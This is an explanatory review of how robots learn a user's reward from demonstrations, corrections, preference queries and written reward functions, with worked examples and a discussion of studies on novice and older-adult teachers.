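# Learning a user's reward from interaction in robotics: demonstrations, written reward functions and questions to the human

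## What is a user's reward, and how can a person convey it to a robot?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics that studies how a robot can infer how a person wants a task done from what that person does or answers. The word *reward* comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. In reward learning, the better a way of doing the task suits the person, the higher its score. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes the reward function as encoding both what a robot should do and how it should do it, and calls designing one by hand extremely challenging for complex tasks. Researchers have therefore turned to learning it from people. For a robot that serves one household, the relevant person is the user, whose reward the robot cannot observe directly.

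### Why the robot has to learn from its own user

On some matters, people differ too much for a manufacturer to fix one reward for everybody. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five adults aged between 65 and 85 about a total of 173 household tasks. For each task, the participants said whether a robot should do it now, do it later, remind them about it or leave it alone. Agreement was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is full, averaged 0.23 across pairs of participants. One participant would trust a robot to mix the batter for a birthday cake, while another was particular about cooking and preferred to do it alone. Participants would have needed an average of 76.5 rules per 100 scenarios to write down their preferences explicitly. The sample was small, though, and the interviews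 concerned who does a task and when, not how the robot moves.

People agree on some aspects of how a machine should move but not on others. In one of Bıyık's driving experiments, users' preferences varied widely on keeping to the centre of the lane and on distance from the edge of the road, but were very similar on speed and on avoiding collisions. A manufacturer could plausibly preset speed and collision avoidance but would still have to leave the other two open. In another driving task, however, one user preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

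Some of what a household robot needs to know is specific to the home. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching robots about people's belongings, lists who owns an object, what it means to its owner and where it should go. The answers to a questionnaire on installation day could go out of date. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that objectives differ between users and can change from task to task and even from day to day.

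Large pretrained robot models have not removed the problem, because they can complete a task while ignoring how the user asked for it to be done. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models, all neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Each prompt stated both the task and the user's preference. On preferences about motion, such as avoiding a certain object, the strongest model, π0.5, completed the task in 97.5% of runs, but its satisfaction score was only 24.4% of the available marks per completed run. The tests took place in simulation, and the researchers chose preferences that a program could score automatically, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a real kitchen.

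### Trajectories, features and the reward function

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in one attempt at a task. For an arm that fetches a cup, it consists of the arm's positions and motor commands from lifting the cup to setting it down. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a trajectory that may matter to the user, such as its length or how close it comes to a laptop. A *reward function* is a rule that scores trajectories by how well they match what the user wants.

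The most common form is a weighted sum:

R = w · Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …

Φ (phi) is the list of feature values for a trajectory, and w is the list of weights, one per feature. A positive weight means that the user wants more of the feature, a negative weight means less, and a large weight means that the user cares a lot about it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) computes Φ by adding up the features at every moment of the trajectory. It also takes the features as given, so the robot only has to learn the weights. This makes the problem tractable, but it assumes that somebody has already listed everything the user cares about.

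Losey and colleagues simulated a robot that carries coffee for a person who would rather the coffee not pass over a laptop. A simplified version needs two features, path length and exposure of the laptop, and three possible paths. Path A goes straight over the laptop, path B takes a wide detour, and path C cuts the corner. A hurried user has weights (−2, −1), so each unit of length lowers the reward by 2 and each unit of exposure lowers it by 1. A careful user has weights (−1, −3). Path A has length 1 and exposure 1, so its reward for the hurried user is (−2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = −3. The other five rewards are calculated the same way.

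| Path | Length | Laptop exposure | Reward, hurried user | Reward, careful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −3 |

The hurried user wants path A and the careful user wants path B, so no single factory setting suits both. Always taking A gives the careful user 2 points less than B, always taking B gives the hurried user 1 point less than A, and always taking C gives each user somewhat less than their preferred path. Suppose the robot starts out believing that the two users are equally likely. The average rewards are then −3.5 for A, −3 for B and −3.25 for C, so a robot that had to move at once should take B, the detour. A hurried user would then wait longer than necessary.

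Path C shows a limit of the weighted sum. Its features lie exactly halfway between those of A and B, so its reward is always the average of theirs, and no choice of weights can put C strictly first. The model cannot represent a user who likes the compromise best, at least with these two features. Bıyık found a similar limit in a variant of mini-golf where users assigned different scores to eight targets. Under a linear reward, the best shot always lies near a corner of the area the robot can reach, so the linear learner kept exploring the boundaries. A more flexible model, whose reward could rise and fall in the middle of the area, predicted users' choices significantly better after the same 15 questions.

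### Ways to convey a reward

A user can convey a reward by *demonstration*, a trajectory that shows the robot how to do the task. In *kinesthetic teaching* the user moves the robot's arm by hand, and in *teleoperation* the user steers it with a joystick, keyboard or other controller. The careful user would guide the arm around the laptop. The robot can then look for the weights that best explain the route, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

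In *reward specification*, someone chooses the features and writes down their weights instead of giving demonstrations. The careful user would have to know that laptop exposure is a feature and that −3 is a sensible weight for it when the weight on length is −1.

A *preference query* requires less of the user. The robot shows two or more trajectories, and the user picks the best one. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a driving study in which a program learned a person's preferred driving style from comparisons between pairs of trajectories.

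The fourth input, a *correction*, is a change the user makes to the robot's motion during a task. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gives the example of a robot that attaches a chair leg at the wrong angle. The user steps in and fixes only that part of the motion. In the coffee example, the user would push the arm sideways as it nears the laptop.

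People also reveal what they want without meaning to teach anything. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a robot can learn from a row of neatly aligned shoes by the front door, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them. It can also learn from being switched off in a panic, because the person could have let it carry on.

### Copying actions and learning a reward

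*Learning from demonstration* covers any method by which a robot learns a task from demonstrations. Many such methods train the robot to reproduce the user's actions in similar scenes, without inferring a reward. This can work well as long as the scene stays similar. When Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations of single preferences, it reached a satisfaction score of 82% in the layouts it had trained on. In unseen layouts, with the same tasks and preferences, the score fell to 28% because the copied behaviour had become tied to the arrangement of the objects. Much of that drop came from failing the task, since task success fell from 85% to 37% and a failed run earned no satisfaction marks.

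A learned reward gives the robot a reason for the motion that it can apply elsewhere. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a robot that has memorised the detour of path B may carry the coffee directly over the laptop, whereas one that has learned the weights (−1, −3) measures the exposure of each path in the new layout and plans again. Losey and colleagues describe a similar case within a single task, in which a person pushes the robot closer to one table and it then also moves closer to a second table without being touched there.

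Their laptop simulation compared two robots that responded differently to a push. The first bent its planned path in the direction of the push and learned nothing about the user's objective. The second used the same bent path as evidence about the weights and replanned the rest of the route. It learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections, and the simulated user needed fewer corrections and less effort than with the first.

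However, the advantage depends on getting the weights right. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. One version of the system learned a reward from five teleoperated demonstrations. In several cases it gave too much weight to avoiding the block, which did no visible harm in the training scene. In a test scene with the block closer to the robot, the arm did not try to reach the goal, because the penalty for going near the block outweighed everything else. A learned reward can therefore also fail in a new situation, by consistently pursuing the wrong trade-off. Li and colleagues did not run a reward learner on their tasks, so their figures show how brittle copying can be, but not whether a learned reward would have done better.

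### From a choice to a belief about the weights

To learn from any of these inputs the robot needs a model of how a person's reward leads to the person's behaviour. People are not perfectly consistent. A careful user may pick path A by mistake, or pull the arm a little too far. The usual way to allow for this is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability growing exponentially in reward. In the general form that Jeon and colleagues give, the probability that a user with weights w chooses option c is

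P(c | w) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

where R is the reward under those weights and the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ the user could have chosen. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The *rationality coefficient* β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. For the careful user, path B scores 2 points higher than path A, so the model predicts B about 88% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for an option that is good enough on average. The more reward the person is willing to give up, the lower β is. Doubling both of a user's weights leaves the ranking of the paths unchanged but has the same effect on the predicted choices as doubling β. This is one reason to limit the size of the weights, as Bıyık and colleagues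 do.

Each kind of input has a different set of options. In a preference query, the options are the trajectories on the screen, and both the user and the robot know them. In a demonstration, the robot assumes that the user chose from all possible trajectories, and in a correction, from all the pushes they could have given. A user who writes a reward function chooses it from all the functions they might have written, and the model scores each function by the behaviour it would produce. The robot can therefore treat a written reward as evidence about what the user wants rather than as a definitive statement of it. Jeon and colleagues note that when nobody has listed the options, the robot can be wrong about what else the user could have done, and so draw the wrong conclusion from what the user did.

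The robot keeps its knowledge as a *belief*, a probability for each candidate set of weights. Bayes' rule says how the belief should change after the user makes a choice:

P(w | c) ∝ P(c | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the belief before the choice, and P(c | w) comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot multiplies the two numbers for each candidate and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the probability of weights that made the observed choice likely and lowers that of the others. The coffee example has only two candidates, each starting at 0.5. Real systems have to consider a continuous range of weights, for which the exact calculation is often intractable, so they use approximations such as random samples.

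### Cost, error and reliability

The *burden* on the user is the time, physical effort and mental effort that teaching takes. Losey and colleagues measured how hard and for how long participants pushed the robot arm during 15-second tasks. The NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, measures the mental, physical and other demands that people feel during a task. Waiting is also part of the burden. Several participants in the robot-arm study by Bıyık and colleagues complained about the roughly 45 seconds the system took to generate each preference query.

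*Error* is the distance between the learned reward and the true one, and researchers measure it in two ways that can give conflicting results. The first compares the weights. Bıyık and colleagues take the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights the robot considers possible, averaged over the robot's belief. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The hurried and careful users' weights score 0.71 against each other, although the two users want opposite paths. A robot that starts out considering the two users' weights equally likely scores 0.85 with the careful user before it has learned anything.

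The second measure is *regret*, the true reward the user loses because the robot acts on the reward it learned. If the robot mistakes the careful user for the hurried one and chooses path A, the regret is −2 − (−4) = 2 points. The opposite mistake gives the hurried user a regret of 1 point. Regret is closer to what the user would notice, but computing it requires knowing the true reward, which nobody can observe. Researchers avoid this problem in simulations by giving an artificial user known weights. In their study with real people, Losey and colleagues set the objective themselves and showed participants the desired motion. Their performance results therefore concern how well people can convey a goal they were given, which may be easier than conveying a vague wish of their own.

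*Reliability* means that the result holds across users and in new situations. The arm that never reached for its goal shows that a low error in the room where the teaching took place does not establish reliability. Who did the teaching also matters. Six of the 15 people in that study already had experience in robotics, and many participants still struggled to steer the arm.

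## Why do novices find it hard to teach a robot?

*Novices*, people with no background in robotics or machine learning, find it hard to teach a robot because they have to steer its arm, keep several goals in mind at once, guess what the robot has learned so far, and choose examples that cover the situations it will face. Most studies of novice teachers used robots that copy motions and do not infer a reward, so their results concern the quality of the demonstrations, regardless of how the robot uses them.

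### Controlling many joints at once

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a robot's hand. An arm with seven joints has one more than that, so its elbow can swing while the hand stays still. A teacher who watches only the hand isn't choosing the posture of the rest of the arm. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should We Teach Robots?* that a user can guide an arm into a posture that completes the current movement but makes the next one awkward.

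The problem gets worse in tight spaces. In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022) asked 27 people to guide a seven-joint arm to buttons on two faces of a cardboard box. One face was easy to reach, but for the other they had to manoeuvre the arm around the box. When a model was trained on these demonstrations, 86% of its paths to buttons on the easy face and 73% on the awkward face succeeded without a collision. For new points on the same faces, the success rate stayed at 86% on the easy face but fell to 62% on the awkward one.

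Sakr and colleagues also cite three physical errors that Fischer and colleagues found to be common in a 2016 comparison of ways to control a robot. One is pressing too hard on the gripper's fingers. The fingers are closest to the object and look like a handle, but they are meant for gripping, and pushing on them can strain the gripper instead of turning the arm's joints.

People also move the arm into a *singularity*, a posture in which no movement of the joints can take the hand in a certain direction. The simplest case is a fully stretched arm, whose elbow does not bend when someone pushes the hand straight back towards the shoulder. Postures near a singularity also cause trouble, because a small movement of the hand requires a large movement of the joints. In an arm with two equal links, an elbow 5° short of straight has to turn about 16 times as fast as one at a right angle to draw the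 hand in at the same speed.

The remaining error is *self-collision*, in which one part of the robot hits another, such as the forearm hitting the body. A novice who is watching the hand and the target can easily miss it. Fischer and colleagues did not examine how these errors affect what the robot learns.

### Guiding by hand, joystick or gesture

If the arm is hard to move by hand, a different interface might help. Vanc and colleagues had eight people aged 24 to 40 teach a robot three tasks by physically guiding its arm (kinesthetic teaching), with a joystick and with hand gestures. The tasks were dropping a peg into a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe and wrapping a cable around a fixture. For gestures, a sensor tracked the user's hand, and the robot followed it while the hand was closed. Seven participants had never controlled a robot by gesture, and five had never tried kinesthetic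 teaching.

The participants produced 168 demonstrations. The robot replayed each one at least three times, except for about 4% that could have damaged the equipment. The researchers counted those as failures. The table shows the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

| Task | Kinesthetic | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg picking | 88.0%, 17 s | 99.2%, 26 s | 92.7%, 38 s |
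| Probe measurement | 83.0%, 20 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 72.2%, 42 s |
| Cable wrapping | 58.1%, 24 s | 53.1%, 65 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The joystick did best at picking up a peg from above, which hardly requires turning the wrist. Kinesthetic teaching did slightly better on the two tasks where the angle of the hand mattered. Its five-point lead over the joystick in cable wrapping amounts to less than one demonstration, because each percentage for that task is based on only 16. The differences in time are more convincing, since a joystick demonstration of cable wrapping took more than twice as long as a kinesthetic one.

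Participants also rated their workload from 1 to 7 on a modified NASA-TLX. Mental demand averaged 1.71 for kinesthetic teaching, 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. The joystick had the lowest physical demand, at 1.57. Everyone found kinesthetic teaching the easiest, although two people would rather use gestures in future.

Most failed replays came from poor handling, not from misunderstanding the task. The grasp slipped, the probe missed its point, the user left out the final placement, or the cable did not go round enough times. Joystick users had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns and think about which button to press. When users gestured, the sensor sometimes lost track of their hand.

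The robot replayed each demonstration in the arrangement in which the user had recorded it. The percentages therefore measure the quality of the recordings, not *generalisation*, which is the robot's ability to apply what it has learned to a new case, such as a peg in a new position.

### Keyframes and forgotten obstacles

Recording less of the movement also makes the arm easier to handle. In a *keyframe* demonstration, the teacher moves the arm into a pose, tells the robot to record it, and goes on to the next pose. The robot works out the motion in between, so pauses and wobbles do no harm. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) compared this with recording the whole movement. In the study, 34 students without experience in robotics or machine learning taught a humanoid robot with seven-joint arms.

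Keyframes helped with gestures such as a salute. Two animation experts rated the keyframe versions higher on average, though the difference was significant only for how close the gesture came to perfection. Akgun and colleagues partly attribute this to the difficulty of moving a seven-joint arm smoothly. Whole movements worked better for tasks with a physical goal, such as inserting a block through a hole or closing a box. Sixteen of the 34 students succeeded fully with whole movements, compared with nine with keyframes. Keyframe demonstrations also took longer, averaging 34 seconds compared with 19. The students rated the two methods about equally.

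The result was poorer partly because the students had to attend to more than one thing. They often recorded the poses that led to the goal but forgot those that would have taken the arm around an obstacle. Many noticed only when the robot hit something, and then added the missing poses in another demonstration. A recording of a whole movement includes the person's detour around the obstacle whether or not they think about it, but with keyframes they have to remember to record the detour. The careful user in the coffee example could make the same mistake by recording the start and end of the trip but not the way round the laptop.

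The evidence for this is imperfect because the researchers had not explicitly told the students to avoid collisions, so some may have been satisfied with a robot that bumped into things on its way to the goal. The students also practised less before giving keyframes. They hardly moved the arm in 17 of the practice sessions for keyframes, compared with four of those for whole movements.

Correcting a faulty skill may be easier than teaching one from scratch. In a later part of the experiment, 22 of the students could step through the keyframes and edit them. Ten succeeded fully when they started with their own demonstration, and 14 did when they started with a slightly faulty one that the researchers supplied. Everyone worked on the supplied demonstration last, so experience may account for some of the improvement.

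### Guessing what the robot has learned

A teacher who handles the arm perfectly can still teach badly by showing the wrong examples. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, proposed two measures of this. Let B be the set of cases the robot should be able to handle, R the set it can handle after the teaching, and b the set of demonstrations. Then

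efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency = efficacy / |b|

where the bars stand for the number of items in a set. If a tray holds 100 plants and the robot can pick up 60 of them after five demonstrations, efficacy is 0.6 and efficiency is 0.12.

They also defined three ways for teaching to fail. An *incorrect demonstration* does not show the task at all, for instance because the teacher picks up the wrong plant. *Undemonstrated states* are cases that the robot still cannot handle when the teacher stops, which suggests that the teacher overestimated what the robot had learned. An *ambiguous demonstration* teaches the robot little or nothing new, usually because it resembles an earlier one, which suggests that the teacher underestimated what the robot had learned from the earlier one.

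In one experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze. The robot was supposed to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. With no feedback, median efficiency was 7.6%. Only seven people did reasonably well. Novices tended to stop after too few demonstrations.

The same people then taught the robot while looking at a picture that showed in green the paths on which the robot would succeed and in red those on which it would fail. The picture was updated after each demonstration. Median efficiency rose to 13.4%, and everyone came close to full coverage of the start zone. With rules about where to demonstrate next, median efficiency was 14%, not significantly higher than with the picture alone. Apparently most people could choose sensible examples once they could see what the robot had learned.

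A household task has too many possible cases to show in such a picture. Sena and Howard therefore ran a second experiment with 36 workers at a plant nursery, who taught a seven-joint arm to pick any of 100 plants from a tray and drop it into a bin. Each worker taught for three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The workers were split into four groups of nine. The first group got no feedback during a session. The second saw the robot repeat the case they had just shown it. The third watched the robot try five fixed test plants, at the corners and in the centre of the tray, after every demonstration. The fourth chose when to test the robot and on which plant.

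| Feedback during teaching | Mean efficiency | Incorrect demonstrations | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.78% | 4 | 499 | 54 |
| Repeat of the last case | 13.89% | 0 | 619 | 51 |
| Five fixed test plants | 23.54% | 3 | 827 | 6 |
| Tests chosen by the worker | 15.34% | 3 | 485 | 39 |

Seeing the last case again seems to have helped workers notice when they had picked up the wrong plant, but it didn't show them how the robot would perform in other cases. Workers who chose their own tests did little better, so novices may not know how to test a robot's abilities. Testing the robot on a fixed set of plants nearly eliminated redundant demonstrations.

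That group nevertheless left the largest number of plants that the robot could not pick. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so five attempts added about two minutes to every demonstration and left time for only about six or seven demonstrations in a session. The workers may have run out of time, or they may have stopped too early. This problem doesn't show up in the efficiency measure. A teacher who gives two demonstrations and leaves the robot able to pick 30 plants scores 0.15, while one who gives five and leaves it able to pick 60 scores only 0.12, even though someone who has to use the robot would probably prefer the second result.

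By Sena and Howard's figures, efficiency was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as high with good feedback as without it. This is an increase of roughly 70–75%, though they summarise it as an improvement of about 169–180%.

### Does practice help?

Across all four groups, the nursery workers' efficiency did not improve significantly over the three sessions. However, the group with the fixed test plants pulled ahead. Its lead over the two other groups with feedback was not significant in the first session, but by the third its efficiency had reached 27%, while the other three groups were between 11% and 14%.

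Sakr and colleagues found a clearer benefit from practice alone. Their participants, who had anywhere from no experience with robots to six years or more, taught the button task in two sessions on different days. The researchers didn't tell them how to teach and only asked them to reflect on the first session before coming back. Success rose from 70% to 88% on the buttons they had demonstrated and from 69% to 79% on new points.

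The two results are compatible if practice mainly improves how well people handle the arm. In the button study, the researchers decided which nine buttons on each face to demonstrate, so participants only had to get better at guiding the arm to them. The nursery workers had to decide which plants to show, and without informative feedback they could not learn which choices were good. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks and participants differed in other ways.

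People also improved at different rates. Fifteen of the 27 fell short of 80% success in the first session. As a group, these slower learners improved from 60% to 86%, while the other 12 improved from 81% to 90%. Some of this catching up is expected, because Sakr and colleagues grouped people by their first session, so the slower learners included people who merely had a bad first day. Experience with robots poorly predicted who would do well. Six of the 12 quick learners reported some, but so did four of the 15 slower ones.

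### Training the teacher with machine teaching

If practice without information is not enough, a computer could supply the information. *Machine teaching* is a method for calculating which examples would teach a given learning algorithm best. An ordinary learning algorithm starts with examples and looks for the skill behind them. Machine teaching starts with the skill and looks for the examples:

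choose D to minimise ‖θ̃ − θ‖, where θ̃ = A(D) and D has at most N examples

Here θ (theta) is the list of numbers that defines the desired skill, A is the robot's learning algorithm, and θ̃ is the list that A learns from the set of examples D. The expression ‖θ̃ − θ‖ is the distance between the two lists.

The calculation needs the correct skill as an input, and anyone who could supply it could program the robot directly. Howard and his colleagues at King's College London therefore use machine teaching to train people. Novices practise teaching a skill that is already stored in the computer, in the hope that better teaching habits will carry over to skills that are not.

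Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, trained people to choose varied examples. Their robot was a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Participants used sliders to pick two states, each a combination of angle and speed, and the computer added the correct motor command with a little noise. Those in the guided group saw a score out of 100 for their choice:

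score = 100 × |det Φ|

The two columns of the matrix Φ hold the features of the two example states. If both columns have length 1, the determinant is the sine of the angle between them. Multiplied by 100, this gives a score of 17 for two nearly identical examples, 10° apart, and 100 for two at right angles.

The score penalises similar examples because noise does more damage when examples lie close together. Suppose a robot has to learn how its push should grow with distance, and one of two examples is off by 1 unit of force. The learned slope is wrong by 1 unit per centimetre if the examples are 1 cm apart, but by only 0.1 if they are 10 cm apart. The score depends only on the chosen states, not on the correct skill, so in principle a robot could also use it for skills that nobody can write down.

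The study split 32 participants between a guided group and a control group. Aoyama and Howard report up to 66.5% less error in the learned skill, but the difference in error reduction between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Guidance significantly improved the choice of examples while the score was visible, but almost none of the improvement remained when participants taught the same skill again without the score. Yet on a second skill, which they had never practised with guidance, the guided group's choices improved significantly more than the control group's. It is hard to see why a habit would transfer to a new skill but disappear from the old one, so the result needs to be replicated.

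Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, divided the work the other way round. The computer picked the states, because novices find that difficult, and the participant showed what the robot should do in each. For a robot that learns by a form of linear regression, the researchers derived a limit on the error:

‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ ‖M‖ × ‖u − ū‖

M depends on the states, which the computer has already chosen, so the teacher can reduce only the second factor, the gap between the actions they give (u) and the ideal ones (ū). After each demonstration, the guided group therefore saw their own action and the ideal action as two arrows on a screen, which showed how far off they were in direction and strength.

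The researchers ran the experiment with 32 people on a simulated arm and another 32 on a small physical arm. Everybody first taught the arm, without help, to move its hand to a point and to move it to a line. They then practised teaching the point skill for eight rounds, some people with guidance and others without, and finally taught both skills again without guidance.

By the last guided round, error on the point skill had fallen by 69.40% in the simulation and 88.26% on the physical arm. Zhu and colleagues report the average of the two, a 78.83% improvement, which was measured while people were still receiving help. In the simulation, the reduction shrank to 51.47% once the arrows were gone. On the line skill, which participants had not practised, error fell by 50.03% in the simulation and 77.34% on the arm, an average of 63.69%. This average is more relevant to a robot at home because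 it measures how well people teach a new skill without help. Most people in the control groups adjusted the direction of their actions but not the strength, and improved little or not at all.

Sun, Zhu and Howard used the same idea to train people to give rewards in a follow-up, *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025). Twenty participants saw a robot's position and a proposed movement on a screen and rated the movement with a slider. Each round of teaching consisted of eight ratings. The guided group also saw the ideal rating during five training phases, which taught them in turn how that rating depended on the robot's position and on the direction and size of the movement.

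After training, the robot's error on the practised skill fell by 89%. On an unpractised skill, the ratings came 64% closer to the ideal, which was statistically significant. The robot's error on that skill fell by 70%, but this was not significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of moving earn the same total reward in the unpractised task, so better ratings may not necessarily bring the robot closer to the one path they used as a standard.

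The ideal ratings were often not what a newcomer would expect. The researchers' reward function penalised large steps, so it gave the lowest possible rating to one movement that took the hand exactly to the target. The participants learned to reproduce that function. A user at home has no ideal ratings to learn from, and a robot that is still trying to find out what the user wants cannot provide them.

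The people in these experiments were also a narrow group. Average ages were 28 and 26 in the two experiments by Zhu and colleagues, and Akgun and colleagues recruited only students. The nursery workers, who averaged 37, were the oldest group whose age the researchers report, so the benefits remain unproved for older teachers. Zhu and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large difference, 0.9 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They tested retention directly after training, so it is unknown whether people would still teach a robot well months later.

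## What changes when the teacher is an older adult?

Older adults have the same difficulties as other novices when they teach a robot, and many also get tired moving the arm or lose track of the steps. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from age, because few researchers have had older people teach a robot, and some of them did not include younger people for comparison.

*Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) compared older and younger adults who taught a robot by demonstration. The older adults were significantly more critical of the robot's performance and found the process less usable. Their harsher judgement could mean that the robot performed worse after their teaching, or that they held it to a higher standard.

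A teacher who is unhappy with the result needs to know what went wrong. The thesis *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (Botti, 2024), which includes a comparison of older and younger teachers, identifies a lack of feedback during failures as a barrier for users in general. It proposes a system in which the user steps in when the robot makes a mistake. The robot then tells the user in plain terms which feature it associates with the failure, and adjusts its behaviour.

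### Programming a robot arm at home

For *Older Adults' Expectations, Experiences, and Preferences in Programming Physical Robot Assistance*, Ajaykumar, Pineda and Huang (2023) took a seven-joint Kinova arm into people's homes. They analysed sessions with 11 people aged 67 to 94, five working alone and six as married couples. Each session lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours, including interviews. Participants chose household tasks, such as dusting a table or loading a dish rack. They guided the arm by hand from pose to pose and saved each pose on a laptop, much as Akgun and colleagues' students did with keyframes. They also had to switch between a mode for moving the robot's hand and a mode for turning its joints, and press a button to open or close the gripper.

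Moving the arm was hard work. One man breathed heavily, and one couple sat down or took breaks. The oldest participant, a 94-year-old woman, watched her husband guide the arm and did not try it herself. A woman with limited movement in her wrist struggled with the gripper buttons. The researchers had to operate the laptop for two people, one of whom had macular degeneration and could not see the keyboard and screen clearly.

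Eight of the 11 had trouble remembering all the steps. They often forgot to save a pose or change the mode, so the arm reached its limits during teaching or hit something during the replay.

The husband of the 94-year-old pointed out that people often need a robot because they can no longer do a task themselves, and asked, "how are they going to show the robot?" He guessed that at most five of the roughly 100 residents of his building, most of them older adults, would be able to program the arm.

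Four participants, however, liked the mental challenge. One of them was frightened at first but came to love it so much that she would not have changed anything about the method. Another participant enjoyed guiding the robot arm because it felt like an extension of his own.

People's *mental models*, their ideas of how the robot works and what it will do, also affected how well they did. Some worried that they would damage the arm by moving it in the wrong mode. Those who could relate the saved poses to something familiar, such as a car seat that remembers its position, made fewer errors, but they may have known more about technology, so it is not clear that the comparison itself helped. After programming the arm, some participants realised that it could not wash dishes or fold sheets.

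### Separating age from inexperience and the interface

Ajaykumar and colleagues counted 106 difficulties and sorted them by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause | Difficulties | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and robot | 46 | Too little feedback (13), no clear sign of the current mode (12) |
| Ageing | 44 | Forgetting the sequence of steps (21), moving the arm (11) |
| Unfamiliarity | 16 | Understanding programming by saved poses (8), understanding how to move the arm (6) |

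The study had no younger comparison group, so it is unclear which difficulties came from ageing and which from unfamiliarity with the interface. Of the 44 difficulties attributed to ageing, 28 were memory problems, 14 were physical and two were sensory. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have forgotten steps because they were still learning the interface. The students in Akgun and colleagues' study also forgot to record poses. If all 28 memory problems came from inexperience, ageing would account for only 16 of the 106 difficulties.

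Lack of strength does not fully explain the physical problems either. The man who breathed heavily was the youngest participant, at 67, and he and another participant complained of friction in the robot arm. Vanc and colleagues' participants, all 40 or younger, found guiding an arm by hand the easiest method. But their set-up was different, so the contrast could come from the equipment as well as from age.

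The comparison by Hedlund-Botti and colleagues is better evidence that older and younger teachers differ. But it's hard to tell what causes a difference between age groups, because older and younger people also tend to differ in strength, eyesight and experience with technology. To separate these influences, researchers would have to measure them in both groups. They could test the effect of the interface by having the same people use two versions of it. Seelam, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues did some early work on this in *Interface Design for Learning from Demonstration with Older Adults*, which tested the usability of a control and recording interface with older adults before a proposed full study with a robot.

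Preferences may not change steadily with age, either. In the survey *Are older people any different from younger people*, older respondents' preferences for interacting with robots were closer to those of people under 21 than to those of people in between. The researchers suggest that differences may come from spending more time at home or from difficulties with vision, hearing or dexterity. Answers to similar questions also changed with where the questions appeared in the questionnaire, so small differences in stated preferences deserve caution.

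Designers can fix some of these problems without knowing whether age causes them. Ajaykumar and colleagues recommend that the system remind users when they skip a step. It could show the mode controls only while someone is moving the arm, and the controls for saving a pose only when the arm is still. They also suggest letting people choose between several ways of giving the same instruction, without switching between the robot and a screen. A trainer could explain saved poses by comparing them to joining the dots. The researchers based these recommendations on what they saw and heard in the sessions, and have not yet tested whether the changes would help.

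### Do older adults want to teach a robot?

Earlier findings are mixed on whether older adults want to program a robot themselves. According to the review by Ajaykumar and colleagues, those who had only discussed the idea were generally uninterested and wanted a robot that was already set up. Of those who tried programming one, some found it fun and educational, while others thought it was too difficult and a job for carers.

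The review cites *Teach Me–Show Me* (Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues, 2016) for the view that carers should do the programming. Its system lets an older person, a carer or a relative teach a companion robot in a *smart home*, a house fitted with connected sensors and devices. Yet participants generally found the approach useful and easy, and felt able to use it for themselves and for others. The researchers also noted marked differences between individuals, which may explain how the study can support both views.

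What people are teaching also matters. Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, in *Long-Term Co-Design Guidelines* (2021), worked with older adults who lived with a social robot for at least a month and helped design how such robots should behave. Ajaykumar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people may view robot programming more favourably once they have tried it. But someone who enjoys designing a social robot's behaviour may still not want to move a stiff robot arm by hand. Ajaykumar and colleagues also mention interviews published in 2012 by Beer, Prakash and others, in which older adults were generally not open to guiding a robot by hand because they expected it to take too much effort.

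Seeing a robot at work can change people's opinions of it. Beer, Prakash and colleagues (2017), in *Older users' acceptance of an assistive robot*, invited 12 people aged 68 to 79 to a laboratory built like a home. They did not say beforehand that the study was about robots, which reduced the risk of attracting only enthusiasts. Participants watched a human-sized, two-armed robot deliver medication, learn to turn off a light and put objects from a table into a basket.

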